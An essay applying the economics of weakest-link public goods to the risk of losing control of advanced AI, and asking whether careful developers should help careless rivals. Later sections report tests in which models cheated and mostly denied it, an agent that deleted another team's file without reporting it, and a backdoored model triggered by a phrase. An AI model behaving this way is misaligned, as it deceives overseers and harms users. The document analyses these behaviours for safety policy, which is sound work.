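# Loss of AI control as a weakest-link global public good

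## What does it mean to call AI safety a global public good?

Economists call a benefit a global public good if it reaches people in all or most countries and no country can reserve it for itself. Examples include a stable climate and the eradication of a disease. Since 2024, scientists and policy researchers from China, Europe and North America have proposed adding AI safety to the list. They worry that if people lost control of an advanced AI system, the damage might spread beyond the country that built it. If so, every government has a stake in how carefully foreign developers work, and perhaps the largest stake in whichever developer is least careful. This suggests that careful developers should help careless ones, even rivals.

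### The vocabulary

A public good, in the strict sense, is something that one party can use without leaving less for others and that no one can stop others from using. A street lamp is an example, because one pedestrian's use of the light does not dim it for the next, and the household that paid for the lamp cannot stop strangers from seeing by it. Some goods meet only one of these conditions. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give the examples of ocean fish stocks, which anyone can reach but which shrink with every catch, and academic journals, which any number of people can read but a publisher can put behind a paywall. Economists call goods of the second kind club goods.

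An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who did not choose it, such as the smoke from a neighbour's bonfire. Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it, as when a household refuses to contribute to a street lamp but still uses its light. In both cases, the person deciding considers only part of the consequences. A company that tests an AI system thoroughly pays for the staff and the delay, but much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers, so it will tend to test less than the public would want.

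The remaining terms come from AI research. A misaligned system is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. A mild example is a chatbot that flatters its users because the people who rated its answers during training liked flattery. An alignment technique is a method for making a system pursue the aims its developers do intend. In one such technique, a company pays people to pick the better of two answers and trains its chatbot to produce more answers like the ones they picked. The flattering chatbot shows how this technique can misfire. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The closest familiar comparison is a computer worm, which its author cannot call back once it is copying itself between strangers' machines. A misaligned system can still be under control, since a company can withdraw a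 chatbot that flatters its users.

### Safety knowledge and the safe outcome

People use "AI safety" to mean two different things. One is safety knowledge, which includes alignment techniques, tests for dangerous behaviour, monitoring software and the know-how to run them. The other is an outcome in which no AI system anywhere escapes human control.

Knowledge is easy to copy, and sharing it leaves the first owner with no less of it. But the owner can exclude others through patents, trade secrets or state secrecy, and the knowledge is a club good for as long as that exclusion lasts. By contrast, if no AI system escapes control this year, everyone alive is spared the harm, including people in states that spent nothing on preventing it, and nobody can withhold that benefit from them.

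Suppose a laboratory in state A discovers a technique that keeps its own systems under control, and tells no one. People in state B now face less risk from A's systems, though they never paid for the research. But B's developers go on building without the technique, so A's citizens remain exposed to the risks of B's systems. A can keep the technique secret, but it can't exclude people in B from the safety the technique produces.

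Blomquist and colleagues similarly distinguish AI safety, the core good, from the tools that supply it. They observe that states may want to keep the tools private to preserve a technological lead, even where sharing them would make AI safer for everyone. They also argue that the knowledge itself is nearly impossible to contain, because intellectual property protects it only for a time and AI researchers have historically published their papers and code openly. This second argument seems weaker. Companies and governments can stop publishing openly, and a technique that leaks after three years is of little use to a developer who needed it after one. They also concede that computing power, research money and skilled people are scarce and easy to withhold, so a developer who receives a technique may still lack the means to apply it.

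### Where the phrase comes from

In July 2024, researchers from Chinese government and academic institutions presented a working report on AI safety as global public goods at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Blomquist and colleagues describe the report as mainly about governance. In their account, the shared good was the capacity to govern AI, which states could build by learning from one another's policies, and safety was one of several concerns, alongside reliability and fairness. The report lists K. Jia and J. Zhao among its authors, probably the Kai Jia and Jing Zhao who later co-wrote the paper with Blomquist and Siegel.

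The better-known version dates from September 2024, when the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, held its third session in Venice. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants. All three have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, brought the phrase to more readers and compared the meeting to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Gardels had a connection to the meeting, as a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, which helped host it.

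In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the participants warned that loss of human control or malicious use of advanced AI could bring catastrophe for all of humanity. The global nature of the risks, they wrote, made it necessary to "recognize AI safety as a global public good". That is a quick step. They did not define the term, and they did not ask how one state's efforts combine with another's. Most of the text concerns what governments should do:

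- agree on emergency preparedness, including the registration of models and the reporting of incidents;
- require developers of the most capable systems to show before deployment that those systems are safe;
- pay, together with philanthropists, for independent research on safety and on ways to verify what developers and other states claim.

The participants also asked states to treat AI safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over capabilities. They did not propose that a leading developer share its alignment techniques with a rival. One of their suggestions is closer to pressure than to aid: states could require compliance with global standards for access to their markets.

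At the 2025 World AI Conference, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, said that AI itself should be an international public good and reaffirmed China's support for building capacity in the Global South, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Someone who calls AI a public good is asking for wider access to powerful systems, whereas the scientists in Venice wanted an international regime to prevent the development of the most dangerous ones.

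### Three routes to provision

The March 2025 paper by Blomquist and colleagues tries to bring some order to these uses. Its sixteen authors work at institutions including the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and two Chinese universities. They list seven candidates for the public good, from technical safety to human agency, but they don't rank them or recommend policies.

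The paper's central claim is that companies and states, left to themselves, will supply too little safety. Each can benefit from the others' spending on safety, and each fears that a competitor will put the same money into more powerful systems, so they may all end up with less safety than they would have chosen together. The paper takes one possible solution from the economist Mancur Olson, who pointed out that an actor with enough to gain may provide a public good alone, whatever others do. A great power might enforce safety standards for its own benefit and protect everyone else as a result. But great powers acting without coordination could also speed up the race between them, according to the paper.

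Three types of global public good are relevant to AI safety, and each is provided differently. An aggregate-effort good depends on the combined contributions of many parties. Phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals, for example, required both producers and consumers to take part. If AI safety is this type, the danger is that developers move to countries with laxer rules. A single-best-shot good needs only one breakthrough, provided that others can adopt it. One proposed example is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. A weakest-link good depends on the most vulnerable point in the world. If AI safety is this type, states would give priority to basic safety measures and monitoring in every jurisdiction where people develop or deploy AI, much as disease control needs surveillance everywhere because an outbreak can start anywhere.

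The paper discusses the weakest link in three sentences. It does not state the weakest-link rule, under which the smallest contribution sets the level everyone receives, or test whether AI risk follows it. It also does not address who should pay to raise the lowest level, or whether a state should pay to raise an adversary's.

Classifying public goods as best-shot or weakest-link is more useful when we separate knowledge from outcomes. Discovering an alignment technique is a best-shot task, because somebody only has to do it once. Keeping every AI system under control looks more like a weakest-link task. The case for giving techniques to rivals relies on both, since a discovery in one place is supposed to improve control where it is weakest.

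### Who answers for the risk, and who pays

Blomquist and colleagues discuss objections to their own framing at length. One is that it could weaken accountability. At present, people can reasonably say that the leading AI companies, and the states that host them, are responsible for the safety of what the companies build. Calling safety a global public good appears to spread that duty over everyone, which can mean that no one in particular has to act. The framing also raises a commercial problem, because a company that must share every safety advance while paying to find it has less reason to look for one.

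The objection has force against a vague appeal to humanity's common task, but less against the weakest-link version, which singles out the least careful developer. However, that version asks careful developers to pay to remove a danger that the careless one creates. Anyone who thinks polluters should clean up after themselves will want a reason for this reversal, and the only one offered is self-interest, since careful developers would also suffer from the failure.

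States that build no frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, may have a different complaint, that safety requirements would slow their adoption of a technology they have hardly begun to use. Climate negotiations offer a precedent. Developing countries feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industries, and the UN climate convention answered with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Some people reply that safe AI would enrich every economy so much that the distribution of burdens matters little. Blomquist and colleagues are unconvinced, because governments with no say in the rules today cannot base their policy on a promise of future abundance. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report led jointly by a Chinese researcher and a Cambridge researcher, devotes a chapter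 to inclusiveness and to equality among countries in developing and applying AI.

The burden on a state would depend on where a loss of control can begin. If it can begin only where a company trains a frontier system, a state without such companies is not a link in the chain and has little obligation. Blomquist and colleagues would still include that state, because they want monitoring wherever people deploy AI. In a discussion recorded in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, Eileen Donahoe argued that middle powers can also shape the governance of AI safety without controlling where frontier systems originate, and gave Singapore's work on research priorities as an example.

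### The shared interest according to the Singapore Consensus

The second edition of that work, Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. It starts from the premise that misuse or malfunction in one place can cause harm anywhere. It also says that a few prominent accidents can create enough unease to keep everyone from enjoying the benefits of a technology. News of the accidents is enough to spread this second kind of harm, even if no runaway system crosses a border.

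Their proposal is narrower than the Venice statement. It covers "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers can share at little risk to themselves. They compare this to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange while competing for customers. Their leading examples are verification methods, risk management standards and risk evaluations, excluding sensitive intellectual property. Alignment techniques are a harder case because work on them often makes a system more capable as well as safer.

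The contributors observe that models whose weights anyone can download trail the leading closed models by an estimated 3 to 12 months, and that users can remove their safeguards with relative ease. This strengthens the case for counting deployment as well as development, but also the worry about burdens on poorer states. The contributors also judge that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and they call for stronger incentives and accountability. If they are right, some careless developers lack motivation more than techniques, and giving them techniques would do less good than the giver hopes.

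The contributors count as loss of control both cases in which people gradually cede control and cases in which a system works against its overseers. In July 2026 they held that AI systems were not yet capable enough to cause it, though evidence of the abilities it would require was growing.

### The weakest-link argument

None of these groups gives the full argument for helping rivals, but parts of it appear across their work and fit together as follows.

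1. The harm is global. If people lose control of an AI system in one state, people in all or most other states suffer. The scientists in Venice took this for granted, and contributors to the World Internet Conference report wrote of AI's risks that "no nation can remain unaffected".
2. The least careful developer sets it. However much care the others take, the risk that everyone bears is the risk that this developer creates. In the Center for AI Policy's *A Recommendation for the First Meeting of AI Safety Institutes*, the advocacy group put the thought in plain words: without a global consensus each nation must live with the risks posed by "the lowest common denominator".
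3. Raising that developer's level helps everyone, including whoever pays for it.
4. So rivals should help one another. A developer or state that has good alignment techniques should, for its own protection, give them to a less careful competitor, even one it would otherwise want to see fall behind.

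## How does the weakest-link rule work?

The claim that the least careful developer sets everyone's risk applies the weakest-link rule, which the American economist Jack Hirshleifer described in 1983. Economists had usually assumed that a community enjoys the total of what its members contribute to a public good. Hirshleifer showed that contributions can combine in other ways, and that the way they combine affects how much people provide voluntarily. Buchholz and Sandler (2021), in *Global Public Goods*, count the way contributions combine among the four properties of a global public good, along with the two conditions of the strict definition and the distance over which the benefits spread.

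### The island of Anarchia

Hirshleifer's example is a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each resident owns a stretch of coast and decides how high to build the sea wall along it. If the sea rises above the lowest stretch of wall, it floods the whole island, including the land of residents who built higher. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that a nervous resident could build an inner wall around his own land. In Hirshleifer's version, everyone depends on the outer wall alone.

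An aggregation rule is the formula that turns the parties' separate efforts into the level of the good that all of them receive. If x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ are the efforts of n parties, and X is the level they all receive, the three basic rules are:

- Summation rule: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest-link rule: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), the smallest of the efforts
- Best-shot rule: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), the largest of the efforts

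Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates three rules with the defence of a city. If the strength of a single wall depends on the total work of its builders, the summation rule applies. If the defence is only as good as the wall's lowest point, the weakest-link rule applies. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, the best-shot rule applies.

Suppose three parties contribute 2, 5 and 9. The table shows the level that all three receive before and after one of them adds one unit.

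| Contributions | Summation | Weakest-link | Best-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 9 | 16 | 2 | 9 |
| 3, 5, 9 | 17 | 3 | 9 |
| 2, 6, 9 | 17 | 2 | 9 |
| 2, 5, 10 | 17 | 2 | 10 |

Under the summation rule, an extra unit adds the same benefit no matter which party supplies it. Under the weakest-link rule, an extra unit helps only if it comes from the party at 2, and only until that party catches up with the next lowest. If it went from 2 to 8, everyone would receive 5, because the party at 5 would now be the lowest.

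We can't tell which rule applies from the subject matter alone. Caparrós and Finus, in *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology*, give the example of protecting wildlife. Saving a species is a weakest-link problem if its habitat covers several countries, but a best-shot problem if any one of several areas would be enough to keep it alive. Their other weakest-link examples include curbing an epidemic, fighting a fire that threatens several communities and enforcing rules against money laundering within the European Union.

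### Why free riding does not pay

In a 1998 textbook, Jack and David Hirshleifer reduced the weakest-link problem to a two-player game, which Brooks reproduces. Each player decides whether to pay 1. If both pay, each receives a benefit of 2. If only one pays, that player loses the money and neither receives a benefit. In each cell, the row player's net gain comes first.

| | Column player pays | Column player does not pay |
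|---|---|---|
| **Row player pays** | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| **Row player does not pay** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

A free rider gets no benefit in this game. A player who stops contributing while the other continues saves 1 but loses a benefit of 2, ending with 0 instead of 1.

The other two rules can give each player a reason to withhold a contribution. Under the best-shot rule, with the same numbers, one contribution of 1 is enough to give both players the benefit of 2. The player who contributes gains 1 and the player who doesn't gains 2, so each would rather leave it to the other. Under the summation rule, if every contribution of 1 brings 0.75 to each player, each gains 0.5 when both contribute. But a player who withholds a contribution saves 1 and loses only 0.75, so both withhold and get nothing.

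The difficulty in the weakest-link game is that it has three Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone. In the first, both players contribute. In the second, neither does, since a lone contributor would lose 1. In the third, each contributes with a probability of one half. If the other player contributes with probability p, contributing brings 2p − 1 on average and refusing brings 0, and these are equal when p is one half. In this third equilibrium, half the time only one player contributes and gets no benefit from it, and each player's average gain is zero.

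A player who refuses to contribute may doubt that others will contribute, rather than be greedy. With two players, it makes sense to contribute if the other is more likely than not to do the same. The required confidence rises quickly with the number of players. If ten players decide independently, the cost and benefit stay the same, and the good is provided only if all ten contribute, each player has to believe that every one of the others is about 93% likely to contribute.

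The Hirshleifers thought it sensible for both players to contribute, because both prefer that outcome. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that free riding in the laboratory matched the theory, though Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, say that experiments have not supported the assumption that players settle on the best equilibrium. Jack Hirshleifer had also used the rule to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. When a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty, people can no longer shirk and live off the efforts of others.

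### When residents differ

Residents of Anarchia choose how high to build, and they may disagree about it. Each has a preferred height, which is the height they would choose if everyone else would match it. If any neighbour builds lower than this, the resident will match the lowest one, since building higher would be wasted effort. If all the neighbours build higher, the resident will still build only to the preferred height.

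Suppose that the three residents prefer walls of 2, 5 and 9 metres. The first builds 2 metres and the others, seeing this, also build 2. Walls of 2, 5 and 9 metres could not last, because the two residents with higher walls could save money by cutting back without any more flooding. Unequal walls on a real coast would suggest that some owners had another reason to build, or that protection didn't depend only on the lowest point.

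Two metres is also only the best the residents can hope for. Cornes and Hartley prove that every common height from zero up to the lowest preferred height is an equilibrium. If each resident expects the others to build half a metre, they will all build half a metre. Varian shows that two parties avoid this problem if one acts first and the other can see what the first has done. The first mover knows that the other will match any effort up to the other's own preferred level, so it has no reason to choose less than the lower of their two preferred levels.

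In Varian's model, a party's preferred level of effort depends on the ratio between what it gains from a working system and what its effort costs. The party with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone. That party may care little about the result, or it may care a great deal but find the work unusually expensive.

The level of protection under the weakest-link rule can be too low for the group. Suppose two residents, one nervous and one calm, each pay 3 for every metre of wall on their own stretch. The nervous resident values the first metre at 10, the second at 8, the third at 6, the fourth at 4 and the fifth at 2. The calm resident values the first at 6, the second at 4, the third at 2 and any further metre at nothing. The nervous resident would like 4 metres, but the calm one stops at 2, so both build 2, because a higher wall on one stretch alone would add no protection. A third metre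 would be worth 8 to the pair and cost them 6, but the calm resident won't pay 3 for something worth 2. A fourth metre would be worth only 4 to the pair, so the best height for them is 3 metres, which is between the heights each would choose. The nervous resident would gain 3 from the third metre and the calm one would lose 1, so a payment from the nervous resident to the calm one could make both better off.

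Brooks describes a harsher case in which even the first metre of protection is worth less to one resident than it costs. That resident builds nothing, so the other builds nothing either, however much they fear the sea.

These losses come from the differences between residents. Varian finds that if all residents have the same costs and benefits, the level they choose separately is also the best level for the group, regardless of its size. Caparrós and Finus likewise conclude that identical players don't need to coordinate their policies. Both results assume that the players reach the best available equilibrium.

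When parties differ, a larger group tends to make a weakest-link system less reliable. Varian gives everyone the same benefit but draws their costs of effort at random. Under the weakest-link rule, the party with the highest cost determines how reliable the system is, and a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very high cost. Under the summation rule, the party with the lowest cost does all the work, so a larger group does better. If each resident's preferred height is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 metres, the lowest preference averages about 3.3 metres in a group of two and 1 metre in a group of nine.

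### Effort above the minimum

A diagram in Hirshleifer's original paper mistakenly used curved lines to show the combinations of wall heights, one's own and a neighbour's, that a resident would find equally good. Hirshleifer (1985), in a short correction titled *From weakest-link to best-shot*, explained that these lines should have been perfectly straight over the range that matters. If my wall is 3 metres high, then under the strict rule I am equally safe whether my neighbour's is 4 metres or 40. A curved line would mean that I gained a little from the extra height.

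Under the strict weakest-link rule, safety effort reduces the global risk only if it raises the lowest contribution, although people who call safety a weakest-link good often seem to assume that effort anywhere has some value to everyone. Suppose three AI developers have care levels of 2, 5 and 9, and the lowest level alone determines the risk of losing control. The risk would stay the same if the most careful developer moved from 9 to 10, or even if it dropped to 2. If two developers share the lowest level, raising one of them does not reduce the risk until the other rises too. Under this rule, even the independent safety research that the scientists in Venice called for would reduce the global risk only if the least careful developer used its results.

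I doubt many supporters of the weakest-link argument would accept all of this, but the case for helping rivals gets much of its strength from the same feature. Under the summation rule, a careful developer can reduce the global risk just as well by improving its own safety, so it has a reason to help a rival only if the rival's improvement would take fewer resources. Under the strict rule, further work on its own safety does not reduce the global risk, so the rival's level of safety is the only one worth raising. If the careful developer's extra work does also protect the world, then a softer rule applies and the case for helping the rival is weaker.

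### Softer versions of the rule

In *Transnational public goods*, Arce and Sandler (2001) consider the strict rule uncommon among international problems. Even some textbook examples fit it badly. Economists have used the defence of a military front as an example, but Brooks points out that in the First World War an enemy could overrun part of a front without the whole front collapsing.

Arce and Sandler therefore prefer a rule they call "weaker-link". Under this rule, adding to the smallest contribution still helps most, adding to the second smallest helps next most, and so on, so effort above the minimum has some value. On Anarchia, differences in the terrain might mean that a higher wall on one side gave some extra protection even if the wall on the other side was lower.

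Hirshleifer's correction gives a formula for such cases, which ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results. With three parties, weights of 1, 1 and 1 give the summation rule, and weights of 1, 0 and 0 give the weakest-link rule. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, contributions of 2, 5 and 9 produce a level of 6.75. Another unit from the lowest contributor then raises the level by 1, while another unit from the highest raises it by 0.25.

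Cornes and Hartley use a more general family, in which a single number, ρ (the Greek letter rho), moves the rule all the way from minimum to maximum:

X = (β₁x₁^ρ + β₂x₂^ρ + … + βₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The β terms are weights that let some parties' contributions count more than others'. When ρ is 1, the formula is a weighted sum. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the smallest contribution, and as ρ rises towards infinity, it approaches the largest. The next table applies the formula to contributions of 2, 5 and 9. Each party has a weight of one third, so the summation rule gives the average, 5.33, instead of the total, 16.

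| ρ | Rule | Level | Gain if the lowest adds 1 | Gain if the highest adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minus infinity | Weakest-link | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | Weaker-link | 3.70 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| 1 | Summation | 5.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | Better-shot (a softer best-shot) | 6.06 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| infinity | Best-shot | 9 | 0 | 1 |

When ρ is −1, an extra unit from the highest contributor has some value, but one from the lowest contributor is worth almost twenty times as much. For any ρ below zero, Cornes and Hartley set the level of the public good at zero if even one party contributes nothing.

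It would be natural to expect a slightly softer rule to produce slightly different behaviour. In fact free riding can return. Arce and Sandler show this with a game in which two players each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units, at a cost of 2 per unit. If one contributes a unit and the other nothing, both receive a benefit of 3. If each contributes one unit, both receive 4, and if each contributes two, both receive 8. After subtracting costs and filling in the remaining combinations, they arrive at these net gains, again with the row player's first:

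| | Column gives 0 | Column gives 1 | Column gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row gives 0** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 3.5, −0.5 |
| **Row gives 1** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 4.5, 2.5 |
| **Row gives 2** | −0.5, 3.5 | 2.5, 4.5 | 4, 4 |

If both players contributed two units, each would gain 4. Either could then cut back to one unit and gain 4.5, though, and the other would respond by contributing nothing. The only equilibria in which the players don't randomise have one player contributing a single unit while the other free rides. But another of Arce and Sandler's weaker-link games, where a lone unit brings a benefit of 2 instead of 3, has seven equilibria without randomising, including one where both players contribute two units.

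Cornes and Hartley find a similar problem even when the rule is almost indistinguishable from the strict one. If n residents have equal walls, one who lowers a wall by a small amount reduces everyone's protection by the same amount under the strict rule, but by only about 1/n as much under a very slightly softer rule. Each resident therefore has a reason to contribute less under the softer rule. In one example, each resident divides an income of 12 between private spending and the wall, and well-being is private spending multiplied by the level of protection. In the best equilibrium under the strict rule, each resident contributes 6. As the softer rule approaches the strict one, each resident's contribution approaches 4 with two residents, 2 with five and 1 with eleven, although all of them would be better off if everyone contributed 6.

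## Does the least careful developer set the risk for everyone?

The islanders of Anarchia can measure their contributions to the sea wall in metres. An AI developer's closest equivalent is a low probability of causing a catastrophe, and the laws of probability limit how the risks of separate developers can combine. If we assume for now that any catastrophic loss of control harms everyone, wherever it begins, then whether the least careful developer sets the risk depends mostly on how much the developers' risks differ and whether they fail for the same reasons.

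### Independent failures

Take three developers over the same decade. The careful one has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the average one 5% and the careless one 20%. Suppose their failures are independent, which means that learning what happened to one developer would tell us nothing about the others. The world escapes harm only if all three avoid failure, so we multiply their chances of avoiding it:

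0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 0.752

The total risk is the remainder, about 24.8%. The table shows how much it falls if one developer improves and the others do not.

| Developer | Own risk | Fall in total risk if it halves its own | Fall in total risk if it cuts its own by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 20% | 9.4 points | 0.94 points |
| Average | 5% | 2.0 points | 0.79 points |
| Careful | 1% | 0.4 points | 0.76 points |

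The careless developer looks like a weakest link in the halving figures because halving a 20% risk removes ten percentage points, while halving a 1% risk removes half a point. If each developer instead cuts its risk by the same number of percentage points, a careful developer's cut lowers the total risk about four-fifths as much as the careless one's. When risks are small and independent, the total is close to their sum. Here the sum is 26%, slightly more than the true total because it counts a catastrophe twice when two developers fail. With risks a tenth as large, the sum is 2.6% and the true total is 2.59%.

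This case belongs to the family of formulas Cornes and Hartley use. As ρ approaches zero, their formula approaches a product of the contributions, each raised to a power. Strictly speaking, this product is a weaker-link rule, but it behaves much like addition here because all three chances of avoiding failure are close to 1.

Even so, there may be a good reason to start with the careless developer. It could perhaps remove a percentage point of risk by taking some basic precaution, such as monitoring its systems at all, whereas the careful developer would have to eliminate its entire remaining risk to do the same. That would make the careless developer's risk easier to reduce, but the careful developer's safety work would still benefit the world. Even if the careless developer reached the average developer's 5%, the total risk would be 10.7%, and further work by any of the three would reduce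 it.

### Failures with a shared cause

Now suppose the difficulty of controlling advanced AI depends only on the technology, so it is the same for all three developers, and that it is unknown in advance. Difficulty runs from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. The careless developer can keep control at difficulties up to 80, the average one up to 95 and the careful one up to 99. If the true difficulty is 85, only the careless developer fails. At 97 the average one fails too, and above 99 all three fail.

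Whatever defeats a careful developer in this world also defeats every less careful one. A catastrophe happens whenever the difficulty is above 80, so the total risk is 20%, the largest of the three. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is the smallest of the three chances:

min(0.99, 0.95, 0.80) = 0.80

This is exactly the weakest-link rule. Halving the careless developer's risk halves the total, but halving either of the other two developers' risks doesn't change it. If the careless developer cut its risk to 5%, the total would also fall to 5%, less than half of what it would be if failures were independent.

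If we think it equally likely that failures are independent and that they share a cause in this way, the total risk is 22.4%. Cutting the careless developer's risk by one point lowers the total by 0.97 points, while cutting the careful developer's by one point lowers it by 0.38, so this is a weaker-link rule.

For these three developers, the total risk hardly depends on which assumption is right. It can't be lower than the largest single risk, 20%, or higher than the sum, 26%, so the careless developer accounts for most of the danger either way. The assumption matters far more when developers have similar risks. If ten developers each have a 5% risk, the total is 5% if they all fail together and about 40% if their failures are independent. All ten are equally careful in that example, so the higher risk in the independent case comes from the number of developers.

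### Do developers fail for the same reasons?

The difference between 24.8% and 20% is the chance that the careful or average developer fails while the careless one does not. The weakest-link rule holds exactly if that never happens, so we need to know how often it would happen.

Developers who use the same methods will tend to share their weaknesses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques with seven general conditions that might defeat them. They tentatively concluded that many of the conditions threaten several techniques at once, though the techniques also differ notably. They describe one of the seven techniques, training on human ratings of a model's answers, as a default part of many developers' training. They cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which a model misbehaved only when its instructions contained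 a particular trigger. Training on human ratings, training on examples of good behaviour and training against deliberate attacks could fail to remove this behaviour, even in combination. A developer could apply all three and miss the problem, and so could any competitor using the same methods.

A sudden jump in capability, another condition on their list, could also catch several developers unprepared at once, because a technique may work up to some level of capability and fail beyond it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the same possibility among the limitations of its own assessment.

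Dung and Mai also discuss the "safety tax", which is whatever a developer gives up to make a system safe, often some of its performance. A developer that refuses to give this up will fail in cases where a more careful one would not. That raises the careless developer's own risk but doesn't contradict the weakest-link rule. Mistakes and accidents are more of a problem for the rule, because a careful company may suffer an error in its safety code or a broken device that a careless competitor happens to avoid.

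Shared weaknesses have opposite effects within a company and between companies. In Dung and Mai's example, a developer uses ten techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing, and any one of them is enough to keep its system safe. If the techniques fail independently, the chance that they all fail is one in ten billion. If they all fail in the same conditions, it is 10%, the same as with a single technique. Between companies, a shared weakness lowers the total risk as long as each company's own risk stays the same. One company's failure is enough to harm the world, and the chance that at least one company fails is lower when their failures tend to coincide. But a weakness common to several techniques is still unwelcome, because it raises the risk of every company that relies on them.

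Tests of current models give some evidence of a common cause. The UK's AI Security Institute gave cybersecurity tasks to five leading models from two developers. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five broke the rules, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, and that most would not admit it when asked. The institute did not prompt any model to cheat. It used another AI model to search the records for violations and treats the rates as lower bounds because that monitor may have missed some.

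Similar rates suggest that both companies' training methods produce the same fault. But the weakest-link rule depends on whether the models cheat on the same occasions, which the rates don't measure. Two models could each cheat in 10% of runs but never on the same task. A better test would check whether the other models also cheat on the tasks that lead the best-behaved model to cheat.

### How unequal are developers?

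Nobody has a reliable measure of each developer's catastrophe risk, but developers clearly differ in how well their systems behave. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, the startup Gray Swan measured how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks while working on their own as agents. Each score is an average over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

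| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These figures do not measure catastrophe risk. An agent can tamper with a score or delete a colleague's file even if it cannot escape human control, and a model that rarely cheats on such tasks might still be dangerous if it were capable enough. The margins of error are also wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the results are still relevant to loss of control. According to Faisal, Anthropic researchers found in August that models that learned to cheat during training went on to show more serious misalignment.

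If catastrophe risks were anywhere near as unequal as these rates, the worst system would dominate the total whether or not failures shared a cause. But the worst system need not come from a generally careless company. One Google model cheated in 8.0% of runs and another in 62.8%. Part of that gap may reflect progress between generations, but people can still be exposed to a company's older or cheaper models. It would therefore be more accurate to treat each system, rather than each company, as a link.

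The ranking of the models also depends on the test. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. This result fits poorly with the idea of a single scale of difficulty. If one developer's systems resist attackers well but cheat often, and another's do the reverse, each can fail where the other succeeds, so their risks come closer to adding up. There may then be no single "least careful developer".

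### Is the most capable developer the real danger?

A careless developer can't cause a catastrophe with a system too weak to produce one. A developer's risk is the chance that it builds a sufficiently dangerous system multiplied by the chance that it then loses control of the system. Suppose a leading company has a 50% chance of building such a system and, if it does, a 10% chance of losing control. Its risk is 5%. A careless follower would lose control 60% of the time but has only a 5% chance of building the system, so its risk is 3%. The leader is more dangerous, although it is much more careful. If the follower catches up in capability, to a 50% chance of building the system, its risk rises to 30%.

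Limited capability seems to have been the main protection in 2026. In its August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Its first claim was that the models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto publication,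 though it made no redactions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) considers the danger that AI systems might take over much of the work of AI research. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. If they are right, a much less careful company with equally limited models would probably also have posed little risk of catastrophe. But carelessness may matter more as models become more capable, and the reviewers thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

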